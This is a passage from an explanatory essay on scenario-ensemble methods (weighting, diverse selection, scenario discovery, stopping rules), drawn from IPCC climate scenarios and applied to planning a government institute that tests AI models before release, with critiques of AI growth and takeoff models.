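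When Trutnevyte also varied the inputs, the ensemble included both the cost and the emissions of the real path. The cost result is weak evidence because the 23% limit was the largest gap found in the same hindcast, and a planner in 1990 would have had to guess it. The emissions result is more independent, but the range was so wide that the test was easy to pass. The hindcast is more convincing evidence that a single cheapest path is a bad guide to what a country will build.

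### Many scenarios from a few models

A team can avoid relying on one model by collecting runs from many, as the IPCC does for its climate reports. Research groups submit scenarios voluntarily, and Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* reports that the IPCC sets no limit on how many can come from each model.

More than 50 models contributed to the database for the latest IPCC report, but four of them produced two-thirds of the scenarios. A single model, REMIND, produced 42% of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. These figures come from *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, a summary by the Norwegian climate institute CICERO of a study by its researchers.

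This affected a widely quoted target. In the median 1.5°C scenario, greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030. Without the scenarios from REMIND, in which emissions fall more slowly at first than in other models, the figure is 50%. Governments used the 43% figure in a 2022 climate agreement, although it depended partly on how many runs one group submitted.

### Weighting by relevance, quality and diversity

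A proposal published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2026 would reduce the influence of near-copies. Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, give each scenario a weight:

weight = relevance × quality / similarity

Relevance and quality scores range from 0 to 1. A scenario might get 0 for relevance if it doesn't meet the temperature goal under study, and a low score for quality if its figures for past emissions are wrong. The similarity number is 1 for a scenario unlike any other and rises as more scenarios resemble it. Beath and colleagues judge resemblance by comparing emissions, the economy, energy use and methods of cutting emissions.

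Suppose five AI models estimate when AI will be able to do all office work. Four are near-copies that give 2030, and the other gives 2050. The plain average is 2034. If each near-copy has a similarity of 4 and its weight is divided by that number, the four together count as much as the fifth model, and the average becomes 2040.

When Beath and colleagues weighted the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios for diversity, the median year in which greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero moved from 2098 to 2088, but the median year for carbon dioxide alone hardly changed.

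Weighting can't add a future that nobody modelled. In the office-work example, the estimates still run from 2030 to 2050 after weighting. Weighting also favours unusual scenarios, including those that are unusual because they are unrealistic. The weights depend on judgements about which differences matter, so Beath and colleagues warn that people could choose weights to suit the story they prefer. Weighting is therefore more useful for correcting an average than for deciding how wide a set should be.

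### Picking the scenarios farthest apart

Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues (2022), in *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights*, describe several ways to reduce an ensemble to a few scenarios. One is to pick scenarios that are as different as possible. A simple version works like this:

1. Put all the drivers on comparable scales, so that one measured in thousands doesn't swamp one measured in single digits.
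2. Start with any scenario, such as the reference case.
3. For every other scenario, measure the distance to the nearest one already picked.
4. Pick the scenario for which this distance is largest.
5. Repeat the last two steps until there are enough scenarios.

Suppose a government wants an institute to test every powerful AI model before its release. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The plan has a fixed budget for 40 testers, who each work 40 weeks a year, so the institute can do 1,600 person-weeks of testing. The two drivers are how many models companies release each year and how much work each test takes. This table gives the person-weeks needed in 16 scenarios:

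| Releases a year | 10 weeks per test | 20 weeks | 40 weeks | 80 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 20 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 80 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

If the team treats each doubling as one step and starts in the top left, it will pick the four corners. These cover the full range of both drivers, which four scenarios picked at random would rarely do. But the plan fails in only one corner, where it needs four times the staff it has. An official could easily dismiss that corner as far-fetched and keep the plan.

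Guivarch and colleagues point out that the method also tends to pick outliers. A run that contains a mistake may be far from all the others in a large ensemble, and so among the first the method picks.

### Publishing the conditions under which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method that starts from the decision instead. In scenario discovery, a scenario is a set of conditions in which a proposed policy doesn't meet its goals, according to Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. The steps are:

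1. State the plan and what would count as failure.
2. Test the plan in every run of the ensemble.
3. Mark the runs in which it fails.
4. Look for a simple description, using as few drivers as possible, that fits most of the failures and few of the successes.
5. Write a scenario that fits the description, and publish it beside one in which the plan works.

The testing plan fails in three of the 16 cases. All three have at least 40 releases a year and at least 40 person-weeks per test, but so does one case where the plan succeeds. A stricter description, 80 releases a year and at least 40 person-weeks per test, excludes that success but also misses one of the failures. With thousands of runs and dozens of drivers, a computer searches for these descriptions, and the analysts decide how to balance covering more failures against including fewer successes.

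The team might publish the case with 40 releases and 80 weeks per test, which needs twice the available staff. This case is much more useful to the institute than the most extreme one, because the plan already fails under these milder conditions.

As with CFG's combinations, the share of cases isn't a probability, so failing in three of 16 cases doesn't mean the plan has a 19% chance of failing.

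Scenario discovery also depends on having a plan to test. A scenario set for a whole government has to inform many decisions, and a future that is harmless to the testing institute could be a disaster for the tax office. A team with no specific decision in mind should probably pick scenarios that are very different from one another, then check them against a few important policies.

### When to stop widening

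A team that tests plans can also stop widening the scenario set when new cases no longer change which plan it would choose.

Suppose the government has a second plan, in which companies pay for each test and the institute hires more people as needed. There are only enough qualified people for 200 testers, or 8,000 person-weeks a year. The fees are harder to set up, so the government will choose them only if the fixed budget fails somewhere in the set. As the team widens the set, the choice changes once:

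| Most demanding case in the set | Person-weeks needed | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 releases, 40 weeks per test | 800 | Fixed budget |
| 40 releases, 40 weeks | 1,600 | Fixed budget |
| 40 releases, 80 weeks | 3,200 | Fees |
| 80 releases, 80 weeks | 6,400 | Fees |

A team that stopped adding cases the first time a new one did not change its choice would have stopped at the second row and chosen the wrong plan. Working out where the choice would next change is safer. Fees fail above 8,000 person-weeks, which is 100 releases at 80 weeks each. If the team has good reason to think the work will stay below that limit, it can stop adding cases. Otherwise, it needs to include a case above that limit and look for a third plan.

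This can save a lot of argument about the widening factor. If factors of 2.4 and 4 both lead to fees, the team doesn't need to settle which is right.

The rule works only for the drivers in the table. Both plans test models before release, but a company might use its most powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Neither plan would cover that model, and adding more releases or longer tests would not reveal the problem. The team has to add a driver for internal use, which it might find by working backwards from an accident.

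### Computed models of AI growth

Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, described in *GATE* (2025), lets anyone generate an ensemble on a website. The model calculates how investment increases computing power and improves algorithms, how these let AI do more of the tasks people are paid to do, and how the extra output pays for more investment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) focuses on AI research. It estimates when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research, and how quickly AI could improve after that.

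| | What people can vary | What stays fixed or is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model, March 2025 | Computing power needed to automate all tasks; cost of expanding quickly; how easily AI replaces human work; limits on large training runs | One planner makes all investment decisions; the list of tasks never changes; data never runs short |
| AI Futures Project's model, December 2025 | Growth in computing power; difficulty of finding new ideas; how fast AI's research judgement improves | AI doesn't speed up chip design or production; data improves in step with algorithms |

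Epoch AI's model has a single planner, so no run can include companies racing each other or one company holding back an AI model. The fixed list of tasks also rules out new kinds of work for people. Workers whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce permanently. An ensemble from this model could therefore miss much of what matters about jobs, which were also the biggest gap in the UK's first scenarios.

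The mathematics also limits the model's highest estimates. The model leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, partly because including it would often make growth go to infinity, which the solution method can't easily handle. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make its estimates too conservative.

The model also solves for the best path for the planner, much as energy models solve for the cheapest. Epoch AI could use Trutnevyte's remedy to generate very different investment paths that leave people nearly as well off. This would add variety, but the model would still leave out rivalry between companies.

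The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different inputs, and the results range from a takeoff within months to one that stalls until more computing power is available. The project doesn't treat this range as complete. Eli Lifland set the late end of his own forecast at 2085 instead of the model's 2062, and gave a 10% chance that even 2085 would be too early. He chose the later date mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

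The December 2025 version of the model forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the version behind AI 2027. Some of that shift came from new evidence, but most came from changing how the model represents AI's help with research, a problem that more runs of the old version would not have revealed.

Models from different teams can also share a structure. Epoch AI's model and an earlier one by the researcher Tom Davidson both use comparisons with the human brain to estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI.

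### A kind of growth that takeoff models leave out

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar gap in the equation that many takeoff models use:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is AI's capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* sets how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, but if *r* is even slightly above 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Modellers don't expect infinite capability, but they use the equation to describe the years before some limit slows growth.

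An analyst who tries every *r* from 0.5 to 1.5 gets scenarios ranging from slow growth to an explosion, but none in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and *A* never reaches infinity. No value of *r* produces that scenario, but replacing *A*^*r* with *A* × log *A* does.

Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely than the equation suggests, because each round of improvement takes time. In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, which halves the time to the next doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed reaches infinity after four years. But if each doubling takes at least three months, because people still have to build the chips, speed is only 32 times its starting level after four years and 512 times after five.

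The missing kind of growth may not matter for a short plan. The two versions of Solomonoff's example are identical for the first 45 months, so a scenario set that covers only three years would lose nothing by leaving one out. For a longer plan, the minimum length of a round should be a separate driver.

A team planning the testing institute could use Ord's argument and the takeoff models to estimate how often new AI models might appear. It would still have to add by hand the number of competing companies, the work each test takes and the internal use of unreleased models, and then check whether any of them would change its choice of plan.
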